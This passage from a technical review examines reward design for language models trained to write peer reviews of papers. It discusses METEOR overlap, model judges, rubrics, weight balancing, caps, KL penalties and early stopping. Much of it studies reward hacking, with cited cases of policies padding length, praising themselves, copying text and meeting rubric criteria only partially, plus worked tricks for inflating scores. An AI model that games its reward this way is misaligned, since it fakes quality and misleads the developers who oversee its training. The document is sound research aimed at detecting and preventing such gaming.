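Because a different model did the evaluation, the gain is probably not just a quirk of the judge used in training. But two language models can share a weakness, and a bias toward long answers is common. ReviewRL's outputs grew longer for about the first ten of its 15 training steps. The seven scores also rose and fell together across systems. Zeng and colleagues conclude that good reviewing requires many abilities at once, but the same pattern would appear if the judge's overall impression of a review influenced all seven scores. They didn't ask people to read the reviews.

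A second judge can miss a problem. Li and colleagues trained one policy on open-ended questions with their small PrefBERT model as the reward, and another with a general reward model of 3 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated the two policies' answers almost equally, at 3.98 and 3.99 out of 5, but human readers found that the general reward model had made the answers long and wordy.

Model judges can also be inconsistent. Su and colleagues asked a language model to choose between reviews by InternReviewer, their trained review generator, and reviews by its starting model. In three runs, InternReviewer won 60%, 50% and 35% of the comparisons. When they reversed the order of the reviews, it won 35%, 25% and 45%. Su and colleagues therefore kept model judges out of their reward.

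That may be too strict, because the two models' reviews were probably close in quality, which makes any judge look inconsistent. A developer can have the judge compare each pair in both orders to remove the effect of position. The remaining random errors largely cancel during training, as METEOR's do, but a consistent preference for longer or more confident reviews would not.

### Checks for completeness, depth and grounding

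ProReviewer is an 8-billion-parameter model that reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims, questions and notes. Every strength and weakness in its review has to cite entries in the log. Fang and colleagues combined the rating score with three other rewards:

- **Validity.** A step loses a point if it contains a malformed command or cites a log entry that doesn't exist. It also loses a point if the policy tries to finish before reading all the main sections.
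- **Completeness.** The review earns a quarter of a point each for having a summary, at least one strength, at least one weakness and an overall score.
- **Quality.** GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scores the review for technical depth and for grounding, meaning that its criticisms refer to specific content in the paper. The reward is the average of the two.

Training began with the scores that a program can compute and added the quality score later, with twice the weight of the others.

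The completeness checks are very easy to pass. This invented review would earn full marks:

> Summary: The paper proposes a graph encoder. Strength: It is clearly written. Weakness: The experiments are limited. Score: 5.

Together with the validity rules, though, such checks can teach a small model to produce usable output. Reinforcement learning raised the share of the fine-tuned model's reviews that were valid and in the required format from 29.2% to 98.7%. ProReviewer's average evaluation score rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but by only 0.15 among valid reviews, so much of the improvement came from producing valid reviews more often.

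Depth and grounding are harder to fake, but a policy could raise both scores by mentioning more tables, equations and section numbers. For example, "Table 3 compares only four baselines, and Section 4.2 does not justify the choice" refers to specific content even if a fifth baseline wouldn't matter. Two people audited 120 points from ProReviewer's reviews. The cited log entries, which are the model's own notes on the paper, supported 98.3% of the points, but only 87.2% of those entries were faithful to the paper. In the others, the model had, for example, misread tables or added explanations that the paper never gave.

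Fang and colleagues report no gaming, and some evidence points against a serious problem. Five experienced reviewers, who didn't know which system wrote each review, preferred ProReviewer in most comparisons, and it also found more deliberately inserted errors than the other systems did. ProReviewer also beat a ReviewRL baseline, but this is little evidence about the choice of reward because both systems were trained on the same rewards. Fang and colleagues had to rebuild ReviewRL because its code wasn't public, and they credit the difference to ProReviewer's design.

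### Closeness in meaning to a human review

Unlike METEOR, BERTScore compares meanings instead of words, but training on it can still make a model's output worse. When Li and colleagues used it as the reward, GPT-4's average rating fell by 0.10 to 3.49 for the 3-billion-parameter model and by 0.74 to 2.47 for the smaller one. The smaller model's rating fell further with BERTScore than with ROUGE-L.

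PrefBERT raised both models' ratings. It has only 150 million parameters, so it takes little compute to run during training, and its developers needed only about 19,000 rated examples to train it. PrefBERT succeeded where BERTScore failed, which suggests that learning from ratings matters more than matching meanings. None of PrefBERT's training examples were reviews of papers, so a developer would probably need rated reviews to train a similar model.

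#### InternReviewer's reward

Su and colleagues applied a semantic reward to reviewing, with POLAR-7B comparing each generated review with a human one. POLAR-7B's training consisted of telling whether texts came from the same policy or from different ones, so it may respond to a reviewer's manner as well as to the substance of the criticism. Its score entered the reward as

closeness = 2 × tanh(POLAR score / 10)

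The tanh function flattens extreme values, so this part always lies between −2 and 2. The rest of the reward consists of rules, several of which block an obvious way to game it:

- **Format and length.** A review earns up to one point for having the five required sections. It gains half a point if it has between 2,000 and 10,000 characters and loses half a point otherwise, so a policy can't keep earning more by writing more.
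- **Searching.** One or two rounds of searching for related papers earn a point. Not searching at all costs a point, and searching too often costs 0.6, because a policy might otherwise go on searching to put off writing the review.
- **Citations.** The numbers in the text must match the reference list. The policy loses reward for duplicate entries, for numbers out of order and for citing the same few sources too often.
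- **Real references.** A program looks up every reference in the log of search results. A single one that isn't there costs the whole review a point.

The published averages are enough to work out where the reward came from. The closeness figures below come from applying the formula to the average POLAR scores, so they are approximate.

| Part of the reward | Starting model | InternReviewer | Change |
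|---|---|---|---|
| Format and length | 1.49 | 1.50 | +0.01 |
| Searching | 0.76 | 1.00 | +0.24 |
| Citations | −0.93 | 0.79 | +1.72 |
| Real references | −0.82 | 0.86 | +1.67 |
| Closeness to the human review | −0.46 | −0.18 | +0.28 |
| Total | 0.05 | 3.97 | +3.92 |

About 87% of the increase came from the two rewards for citations and references, and only 7% from closeness to the human review. The citation and format scores almost stopped improving after 100 steps, while closeness kept rising slowly until the end. InternReviewer mainly learned to cite correctly. This is useful because invented references waste authors' time, but correct citation is a small part of reviewing.

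The check on references also has a gap, because it shows that the policy found the paper it cites but not that the paper supports the point. In one published example, the paper under review speeds up reasoning by letting a small model draft steps for a larger one. The search returned five papers, mostly on planning and prompting, and none on the drafting technique the paper builds on. Citing any of them correctly would have satisfied the check. Su and colleagues still see occasional misattributed claims and invented citations. The correspondence rewards that Taechoyotin and Acuna used for REM-CTX have a similar gap, because a safe sentence about a figure can earn the full reward.

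#### Overlap as a secondary measure

Su and colleagues measured overlap but didn't reward it. They also scored the reviews with a second semantic model, Qwen3-Reranker, which wasn't used in training. The table compares these scores with how often people preferred each system's review to a human one.

| System | Preferred to the human review | Reranker | POLAR | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 0.948 | −2.05 | 0.008 |
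| InternReviewer | 85% | 0.903 | −0.91 | 0.012 |
| InternReviewer's starting model | 80% | 0.795 | −2.36 | 0.018 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 0.769 | −3.67 | 0.010 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 25% | 0.588 | −4.26 | 0.011 |

BLEU-4, which counts matching sequences of up to four words, puts the system people liked best in last place. The reranker gives the same order as the human comparisons. POLAR does too, except that it puts the model trained on POLAR first, while people put that model second. This could be a mild case of metric gaming, but the human results are too coarse to tell. All the percentages are multiples of five, which would fit about 20 comparisons per system, and in that case a single vote would separate each of the top three from the next.

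The improvement on the reranker suggests that InternReviewer's reviews became closer in meaning to human ones. That similarity is only as valuable as the human reviews. If the policy finds a real flaw that the human reviewer missed, a reward based on similarity may give no more credit for it than METEOR would.

### Rubrics written for each paper

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that a judge checks one at a time. *ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model that identifies a given type of weakness in a paper and suggests how to fix it. GPT-5.4 wrote a separate rubric for each training example, using a human-written answer, its own answer and several attempts by the fine-tuned model. Including these attempts meant the rubric could cover that model's typical mistakes. An output that breaks any of the rubric's hard constraints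 gets no reward, however well it does otherwise.

This approach can reward content that a general checklist can't specify. For example, a rubric can require the review to ask for a particular missing experiment, so "more experiments are needed" wouldn't pass. In a human evaluation, ActReview's suggestions were more useful for revising papers, but its technical accuracy still lagged.

Every training example asks about a weakness that a real reviewer had raised, so the policy gets no practice answering that a paper doesn't have the weakness. This could encourage false criticism. Ma and colleagues tested this separately on 360 cases where the paper didn't support the criticism. The rubrics also stay fixed during training, so they can't cover bad habits that the policy develops later.

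### How policies game rubrics

Two studies from 2026 followed this kind of gaming closely. Neither used reviews, but both rewarded long answers that have no single correct version.

#### Planted preferences

Gaming is hard to study because nobody knows an answer's true quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a known flaw to the reward. One judge scored each answer against a rubric. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a certain irrelevant feature: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. The first judge's score, without the bonus, was the measure of quality.

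They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. Gaming appeared in six of the eight combinations. They marked the start of gaming as the step by which the reward had clearly diverged from the first judge's score and the planted feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

| Task | Planted preference | Step where gaming began | Score on the task's benchmark |
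|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

Before training, the model scored 31.7 on instructions and 42.8 on health. Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most harm on both tasks. A serious flaw in the reward can therefore go unnoticed in a short training run. ReviewRL's 15 steps are too few to show how its policy would behave with longer training, although steps in different projects aren't directly comparable.

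Policies usually discovered a feature sooner if it often accompanied good answers early in training. If the same holds for reviews, a policy would quickly pick up habits that good reviews already have, such as citing table numbers or listing many weaknesses, and this gaming would be hard to notice at first.

On Arena-Hard, where another language model compares answers, the self-praising model trained on instructions scored 10.5, and the model trained without a planted flaw scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the same tricks worked on the comparing model, which is another reason not to rely on a second model judge.

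#### Finding the start of gaming

Wang and colleagues also built a detector, an AI agent that reads the training logs without seeing the first judge's score. It compares early outputs with late ones to identify a possible shortcut, runs code to count how often the shortcut appears, and narrows down when it became common. The better of two versions came within 16 steps of the reference date in five runs and missed by 82 steps in the sixth, where the fixed format spread gradually. General coding agents also detected gaming in all six runs but dated it less accurately.

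Simpler monitors, which looked at samples from one step at a time, found nothing in three of the six runs. Showing them the reward didn't help. A single answer that ends by praising itself can seem harmless, and the problem becomes visible only when more and more answers do it. The comparison included only runs with gaming, so it doesn't show how often the detectors would raise a false alarm.

#### Gaming without planted flaws

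In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) kept the judges unchanged. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies then checked the results against the same rubrics.

The main measure was the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical answers, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

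Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied something without stating it, or when it covered the right topic but made the wrong point. Suppose a review rubric includes the criterion "points out that test proteins occur in the training data and explains how this inflates accuracy". A lenient judge might accept a review that only asks about the data split.

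A better judge can't fix a poor rubric. Even with the strong judge, models that graded answers by the rubric rated the trained policy higher, while the same kind of models without a rubric rated the original higher. The answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this was because most criteria checked whether something was present, and few penalized errors or padding. ProReviewer's completeness checks also test only whether something is present, although its quality judge was the strong judge from this study.

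The choice of judge matters, and developers can test a judge before training. In the same study, Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed with the three checkers on only 62% of medical criteria, and nearly all its errors gave undeserved credit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict which known tricks a policy will learn from a particular judge, so that developers can screen judges in advance.

### The rewards compared

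The table includes METEOR for comparison. When the table lists no gaming for a reward, that is often because nobody has looked for it over a long training run.

| Reward | What it measures | Cheapest way to raise it | Evidence of gaming so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR against the manuscript | Shared words | Write more | REMOR-H's reviews were long and repetitive |
| Rating agreement (Zeng and colleagues, Fang and colleagues) | Distance from the average human rating | Give every paper a middling rating | Ratings collapsed to around 6 without fine-tuning |
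| Model judge with a reference review (Zeng and colleagues) | Which review a model prefers | Probably write longer, more confident reviews | None reported in 15 steps, but outputs grew longer |
| Completeness checks (Fang and colleagues) | Presence of four parts | Write one sentence for each part | None reported |
| Depth and grounding (Fang and colleagues) | A model's view of technical detail and links to the paper | Mention more tables, equations and sections | None reported, but 13% of cited log entries misrepresented the paper |
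| Closeness in meaning (Su and colleagues) | Resemblance to a human review | Imitate reviewers' style and usual complaints | Unclear: POLAR favoured the model trained on it |
| Verified references (Su and colleagues) | Whether the search found the cited papers | Cite any paper that the search returns | Occasional misattributed claims |
| Rubric for each paper (Ma and colleagues) | Criteria specific to one weakness | Meet part of a criterion or mention its topic | None reported for reviews, but clear for medical and scientific answers |

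## Setting weights, caps and a stopping point

Every reward that developers have used for reviews is a proxy for quality, so they have to decide how much weight to give each score and how long to train on it. Both decisions depend on how quality changes as training pushes a score beyond its usual range. Most measurements of this effect come from summaries and chatbot answers, but they offer some guidance to a developer who wants to keep METEOR in the reward.

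### Why a score stops tracking quality

METEOR may track quality reasonably well in ordinary reviews, but training reinforces whatever scores high. How much quality suffers depends on why some reviews score higher than their quality warrants.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, discuss several versions of Goodhart's law. In the mildest, the score equals quality plus random noise. If both follow normal distributions, then on average

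gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

This fraction is the square of the correlation between score and quality. At a correlation of 0.33, roughly METEOR's figure for single translations, only about 0.11 of any gain in the score would reflect better quality. Quality would still never fall, no matter how long training continued.

Quality falls when the score depends on something that helps only up to a point. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length even after it stops helping. Scoring reviews with METEOR against the manuscript has the same weakness. A 400-word review is probably more useful than a 100-word one, but few authors would want 3,000 words. Training pushes reviews toward such lengths because they score highest,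 and a correlation measured on ordinary reviews does little to predict how useful these longer ones will be.

### A definition of reward hacking

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in two steps:

1. A score is a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the behaviour of a base policy.
2. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

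For a review generator, the base policy is the starting model and the true reward is the quality of the review. The first step excludes scores that were never related to quality, and the second sets the level of quality below which training has done harm.

In one of their examples, a traffic simulation, higher average speeds were associated with shorter journeys under ordinary driving. A policy trained to maximise average speed made its cars block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast but left other drivers stuck. In all five settings they tested, unrestrained training ended with a lower true reward than the base policy. In the language model setting, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, and its score fell from 16.37 to 9.16.

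The summarizer that Paulus and colleagues trained on ROUGE alone also ended below its starting point. We don't know whether REMOR-H did. Its developers compared its reviews with REMOR-U's, and nobody has measured how METEOR correlates with quality among the starting model's reviews.

The definition is lenient about overtraining. If training improves a model's reviews and then undoes half the improvement, this does not count as reward hacking, even though training went on too long.

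### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall. Collecting human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model played the part of the humans. Smaller reward models learned from its judgements, and a policy then trained on the smaller models' scores. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed this curve:

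R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

Here R is the gain over the starting model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. The constants a and b depend on the reward model.

The slope of the curve is a − b ln d − b, which is zero when ln d = a/b − 1, so the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b times d. The gain falls back to zero at d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

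With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5, or 4.48:

| KL divergence | d | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 1.79 |
| 80 | 8.94 | 1.11 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 225 | 15.0 | −1.25 |

Stopping too late loses more of the gain than stopping too early. At k times the peak distance, the policy keeps k(1 − ln k) of the peak gain, whatever a and b are. That is 85% at half the peak distance, which is a quarter of the KL divergence, and 61% at twice the peak distance.

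A developer can't use the curve to choose a stopping point in advance, because nobody has estimated a and b for METEOR or shown that the same formula applies to it. The KL values also refer to a whole response, whereas GRPO calculates its penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word). A divergence of 20 over a 500-token review averages 0.04 per token.

#### Later results

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. The model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on medical questions in 2026 showed the same rise and fall.

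Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of human preference data to the picture. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. More data raises the limit very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. They recommend letting K grow in line with ln M, because a larger K risks over-optimisation.

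REMOR-H's weights came from 130 votes, and ln 130 is 4.9, so by this rule the KL divergence for a whole review should be at most about 5. This limit is only a rough warning, because the theory treats the quality of each response as independent, while a formula with nine weights can generalise from one review to another. Aouad and colleagues also tested the rule only by selecting or reweighting answers from a fixed model, and left policy training to future work.

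### Pushing ROUGE harder

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested an overlap score in a similar way, with people judging the summaries. A model wrote N summaries of a Reddit post, and a program kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. Raising N selects more strongly for ROUGE without further training. As N rose, quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when reward models trained on human comparisons chose the summaries.

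ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with human raters on about 57% of pairs written by models that had only imitated human summaries. Agreement fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, on pairs from a model trained on human feedback.

The GRPO experiments of 2025 fit this pattern fairly well, since overlap rewards helped the weaker starting models and harmed the stronger ones.

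Reward models trained on human comparisons have the same problem, but it appears later. When Stiennon and colleagues trained policies on an early reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

A developer could run the best-of-N test on METEOR before training. The starting model would write 64 reviews of each of several papers, and experts would compare the highest-scoring review out of 4, 16 and 64 with a randomly chosen one. If the top review out of 64 is no better than a random one, training on METEOR would do little to improve this model's reviews. If the top review is better, that is weaker evidence that training would help, because reinforcement learning can move the model much further from its starting point than selection does.

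### How much influence a weight gives

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a term affects training only through the differences between reviews in the same group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that in large groups, if the terms vary independently, the correlation between a term and the advantage is

weight × spread of the term / spread of the total reward

where spread means the standard deviation within a group. Taechoyotin and Acuna don't report these spreads for REMOR, so the table assumes 0.01 for METEOR and 0.1 for criticism.

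| Weights for METEOR and criticism | METEOR: weight × spread | Criticism: weight × spread | Stronger term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.67 and 0.01, as in REMOR-H | 0.0867 | 0.001 | METEOR, 87 to 1 |
| 1 and 1, as in REMOR-U | 0.01 | 0.1 | Criticism, 10 to 1 |
| 8.67 and 1 | 0.0867 | 0.1 | Nearly equal |

The last row suggests that a METEOR weight of 8.67 isn't excessive by itself. The imbalance in REMOR-H came from combining it with a weight of 0.01 for criticism.

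A developer can measure the spreads by sampling groups of reviews from the starting model, but the spreads will change during training. *SAW* (2026) shows this in a model learning to use software tools, where the reward for correct calls levelled off early while the reward for format kept changing. Once all the reviews in a group score equally on a term, that term has no influence, whatever its weight, so a developer should remeasure the spreads periodically. Terms that rise and fall together also share influence, so METEOR could gain influence from any other score that favours long reviews.

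### Standardising each term

Instead of choosing weights to offset the spreads, a developer can divide each term by its own spread before adding them up:

advantage = sum of weight × (term − group mean) / group standard deviation

Ichihara and colleagues tried this on translation into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability reward had the larger spread. Under ordinary GRPO, a Llama model learned to raise its readability score by writing English instead of Japanese, and another language model preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 36% of the time. With standardised rewards, the figure was 69%.

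Standardising each term before adding them also preserves information that adding first would lose. Suppose two reviews have the same total, one because it scores well on criticism and the other because it scores well on praise. Ordinary GRPO gives them the same advantage, as *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves in general. Standardising first can give them different advantages if criticism scores vary less than praise scores within the group. In *GDPO* (2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues got better results with this approach than with ordinary GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming.

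Standardising the scores risks giving METEOR too much influence. Taechoyotin and Acuna suggest normalising the scores in future work, because METEOR never rose much above 0.1 in REMOR-U's training while some other scores reached 0.8. But METEOR's small spread limited its influence in REMOR-U. Under the spreads assumed here, METEOR had a tenth of the influence of the criticism score, and standardising with equal weights would make the two equally influential. The developer would have to give METEOR a weight of 0.1 to keep the old balance.

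Standardising within each group also magnifies trivial differences in METEOR, as ordinary GRPO does when METEOR is the only reward. A fixed scale, measured once on the starting model's reviews, avoids this. Ichihara and colleagues found that fixed scales also prevented gaming, though the results were slightly worse. They warn that fixed scales can make training unstable when the data vary between domains.

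Balancing scores doesn't fix a bad one, either. When Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward that favoured long answers with one that penalised them, the standardised version scored about the same as the starting model on both.

### Capping METEOR

A cap stops METEOR from adding to the reward above a chosen level:

capped METEOR = the smaller of METEOR and the cap

The obvious place to cap the overlap score is within the range that human reviews score, since good reviews evidently don't need to score higher. Once a policy reaches the cap, lengthening its reviews doesn't increase its reward.

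A single cap for all papers would work badly, because the score depends on the manuscript's length. The 400-word review in the earlier example scores 0.035 against a manuscript of 8,000 words, and would score about 0.07 against one of 4,000. A cap of 0.035 would stop rewarding length at 400 words for the long paper and at 200 for the short one. In REMOR's averages, the starting model scored slightly below human reviewers on the ICLR papers, so a cap at the human average would leave some room for improvement. On the ACL and NeurIPS papers, the model already scored well above human reviewers, so with such a cap METEOR would have had almost no effect. It would be better to cap the score for each manuscript at that of a typical human review of it.

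Nobody has published a test of a capped METEOR reward for reviews. The argument for a cap is that the votes behind REMOR-H's weights covered only a limited range of scores. But a review can still reach the cap by summarising or copying, and the cap does not stop another reward term from making the review even longer.

Capping a score doesn't combine well with standardising it within groups, so a capped term needs a fixed scale. If three reviews in a group of four reach the cap and the fourth falls just short, the fourth gets a standardised score of −1.73, however small the gap.

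### Scoring at a fixed length

Another way to stop rewarding length is to calculate METEOR on the same number of words from every review, say the first 300, so that later words don't affect the score. The policy could learn to put its summary and any copied phrases in those 300 words and leave the criticism until afterwards. Scoring a random 300-word passage would make this harder, though the scores would be noisier. Neither method helps with very short reviews or discourages copying.

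Dividing METEOR by the review's word count has a different flaw, because a single sentence copied from the manuscript would score higher per word than a full review.

Another option is to add a separate length reward. Ichihara and colleagues gave full marks to answers within 10% of the reference's length and less to longer or shorter ones. With a 400-word human review as the reference, an 800-word review would get 0.55 instead of 1. If METEOR has a weight of 8.67, doubling the example review's length adds about 0.30 to the weighted score, so a length reward with a weight of 1 would more than cancel that gain. But in their experiments, ordinary GRPO often raised the other score while the length reward fell, so the weights need checking.

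*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports, less encouragingly, that correcting for length during training didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. In the same experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which matters here because most trained review generators are small. Controlling length removes one way to raise the score, but the policy may then find another.

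### A minimum for criticism

When one objective is much easier than another, changing the weights may not be enough. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that models often pursued the easier reward even when the harder one had a larger weight. It worked better to pay the easier reward only when the harder one passed a threshold. Applied to reviews, the rule would be:

METEOR reward = METEOR if the criticism score is at least t, and 0 otherwise

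For ICLR papers, t might be 0.2, just below the human average. The starting model averaged above that level and REMOR-H averaged below it. The rule's strength depends on METEOR's weight. For a review that scores 0.035 on METEOR, passing the threshold is worth 0.30 at a weight of 8.67 and 0.035 at a weight of 1.

The evidence comes from mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. Criticism is much easier to fake than a correct answer. A policy could meet the minimum by scattering words like "unclear" and "lacks", by deleting neutral sentences, or by attaching a minor complaint to a sentence of summary. The minimum would also reward inventing faults in a sound paper. Once a review meets the minimum, METEOR still rewards length, so the minimum needs to be combined with a cap or a fixed scoring length.

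### Strength of the KL term

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on what training achieves, with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is another measure of distance from the base policy. A given distance lowers the bound more when the correlation r is weaker. For a score with r = 0.3, the bound guarantees an improvement only if the policy achieves more than 95% of the largest proxy gain possible at its distance. A policy trained on METEOR can't be expected to reach that level, so the theorem supports a strong penalty but doesn't guarantee that it will be enough.

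Using either penalty made a large difference in their experiments. The language model started at 16.37 and fell to 9.16 without a penalty, but rose to 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. The difference between the two penalties is small compared with the variation between runs. In principle, though, chi-squared is much stricter about unusual text. If the policy makes a text 1,000 times more likely, the KL penalty grows with the logarithm of that ratio, about 7, while the chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself.

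Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had no advantage over stopping training earlier, since quality at any given distance from the starting model was the same with or without it. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. But Elmakies and colleagues needed the penalty to keep training stable. A developer might therefore set the coefficient for stability and rely on other methods to guard against gaming of the score.

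The KL term is particularly weak at limiting length. Suppose the starting model would end a review at a certain point with a probability of 90%, but the policy has learned to always continue. Continuing adds ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3, to the review's total divergence. If the policy then writes what the starting model would have written, the extra text adds nothing until the next natural ending. Passing five such endings would add about 12, which is less than the divergence at the peak in the worked example, and could double the review's length.

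### When to stop

The reward usually keeps rising after quality has begun to fall, so it can't be used to decide when to stop training. The developer has to save copies of the model during training and score them on something else, such as expert ratings or the detection of planted errors. Elmakies and colleagues chose their final models by results on validation data. This protects against overfitting to the training examples, but it doesn't help detect gaming if the validation measure is the reward or a similar score.

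Stopping training early has the most direct support of these precautions, because quality peaked and then fell in the experiments with reward models, ROUGE and rubrics. The peak is hard to locate when each saved copy of the model has only a few dozen ratings. Since stopping too late does more harm than stopping too early, a sensible rule is to take the earliest copy whose rating is within the margin of error of the best.

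Choosing the best of many copies also favours those that scored well through luck or flaws in the measure. A measure used to choose the model is no longer held out, so the final test needs a different one.

To go further, a developer can collect new human votes on the policy's own reviews, refit the weights and resume training. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance into k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, would add b × d × ln k to the gain. They assume a and b stay the same in every round, and they did not test the prediction. For METEOR, the new votes would at least cover the longer reviews that the original raters never saw.

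## Signs of gaming in the training curves and in the text

Few developers can afford expert ratings for every saved copy of a model, but some cheaper checks need only a program and about a hundred test manuscripts. These checks show where a rise in the score came from, though they don't measure quality. That is often enough to decide whether to keep training or to stop and read the reviews. All but the first compare the trained model with the starting model, using the same manuscripts and prompt.

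### Texts that are not reviews

A developer can run this check before any training, by scoring texts that plainly aren't reviews and comparing them with real ones.

Suppose the "review" of an 8,000-word manuscript is just the paper's own 200-word abstract. Every word matches the manuscript in a single chunk, so METEOR's penalty is practically zero and the score is (10 × 200) / (9 × 8,000 + 200), or 0.028. That is higher than the 0.026 average for human reviews in REMOR's ICLR data. A passage of 500 copied words scores 0.069, which is higher than the 0.063 average for reviews from REMOR-H, the model trained almost entirely on METEOR.

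Even nonsense can score as high as a human review. If "the" makes up 5% of an 8,000-word manuscript, it occurs 400 times, so a text that repeats "the" 400 times has 400 matches. The penalty reaches its maximum of 0.5 because no two of these matches are adjacent in the manuscript, but the text still scores 0.028.

These results depend on the length of the manuscript. Taechoyotin and Acuna don't report how long the manuscripts they used were, though REMOR's prompt limit of 12,288 tokens allowed about 9,000 words.

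| Manuscript length | Score of 200 copied words | Score of 500 copied words | Copied words needed for 0.026 | Copied words needed for 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 words | 0.055 | 0.137 | 94 | 228 |
| 8,000 words | 0.028 | 0.069 | 188 | 456 |
| 12,000 words | 0.018 | 0.046 | 282 | 685 |

NLTK's code would give somewhat lower scores, because it tends to break copied passages into many chunks. If it produced 300 chunks per 400 matches, reaching the two averages at 8,000 words would take about 240 and 580 copied words.

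At any of these lengths, a METEOR score at the human average is no evidence that a text is a good review, or even a review. The same is true of REMOR-H's 0.063, but that score doesn't show that REMOR-H copied anything, because about 730 words of ordinary review prose would also score 0.063 against an 8,000-word manuscript.

Another useful baseline is a real review paired with the wrong paper. If a review scores 0.035 against its own paper and 0.029 against another paper of the same length, common vocabulary accounts for about five-sixths of the score. The eight aspect scores don't change in this test, because the classifiers take only the review's sentences as input. In REMOR's reward, METEOR is the only term that depends on which paper the review is about.

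### A curve for each reward term

The total reward during training is a poor guide to what the policy is learning, because very different reviews can have the same total. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may settle on the easy reward terms and get little practice on the harder ones. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, the reward for correct answers began to fall after about 400 steps of ordinary GRPO. A developer watching only the total could have missed this decline.

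REMOR's training software records the average and spread of each reward function separately, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*. Adding up nine scores inside one function produces only one curve, so each score needs its own function. A function with a weight of zero still produces a curve but doesn't affect the reward, so it can be used to track a held-out measure.

The scale of a plot can also obscure how much a score changed. Taechoyotin and Acuna drew all nine of REMOR's scores on one axis from 0 to 1, where a rise in METEOR from 0.022 to 0.063 would cover only 4% of the axis, even though the score nearly triples. Standardised curves like those for REM-CTX also hide the size of a change. Plotting each score on its own axis in its original units is clearer.

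Plotting the spread of each term within a group shows which term has the most influence on the policy. In the slide-design experiments in *AeSlides* (2026), about three times the spread of the other terms was enough for one term to dominate training.

Each training step uses different papers, so the average METEOR score can change even when the model hasn't. A batch of short papers, for example, will raise it. Scoring saved copies of the model on a fixed set of papers avoids this.

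### Length and distance from the starting model

Plotting review length next to METEOR shows whether the two rise together. If they do, length is the first explanation to test. Hugging Face's software logs the length of the whole output, including any reasoning before the review, so the developer has to count the review's words separately. The software also logs the share of outputs that hit the length limit. If that share is growing, the length curve may be flat only because the limit is keeping outputs from getting longer.

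Length can also fall when a policy games its reward. In *Multi-Objective Aligned Small Language Model Framework for SUD Patient Dialogue Generation*, Naduvilakandy, Jang and Al Hasan (2026) trained a model to play patients with substance use disorder so that counsellors could practise on it. Their full reward combined length with the model's attention to two parts of its prompt: the counsellor's question and a description of the patient's state of mind. When they rewarded only attention to the question, 95% of the replies had fewer than 40 words, compared with none under the full reward.

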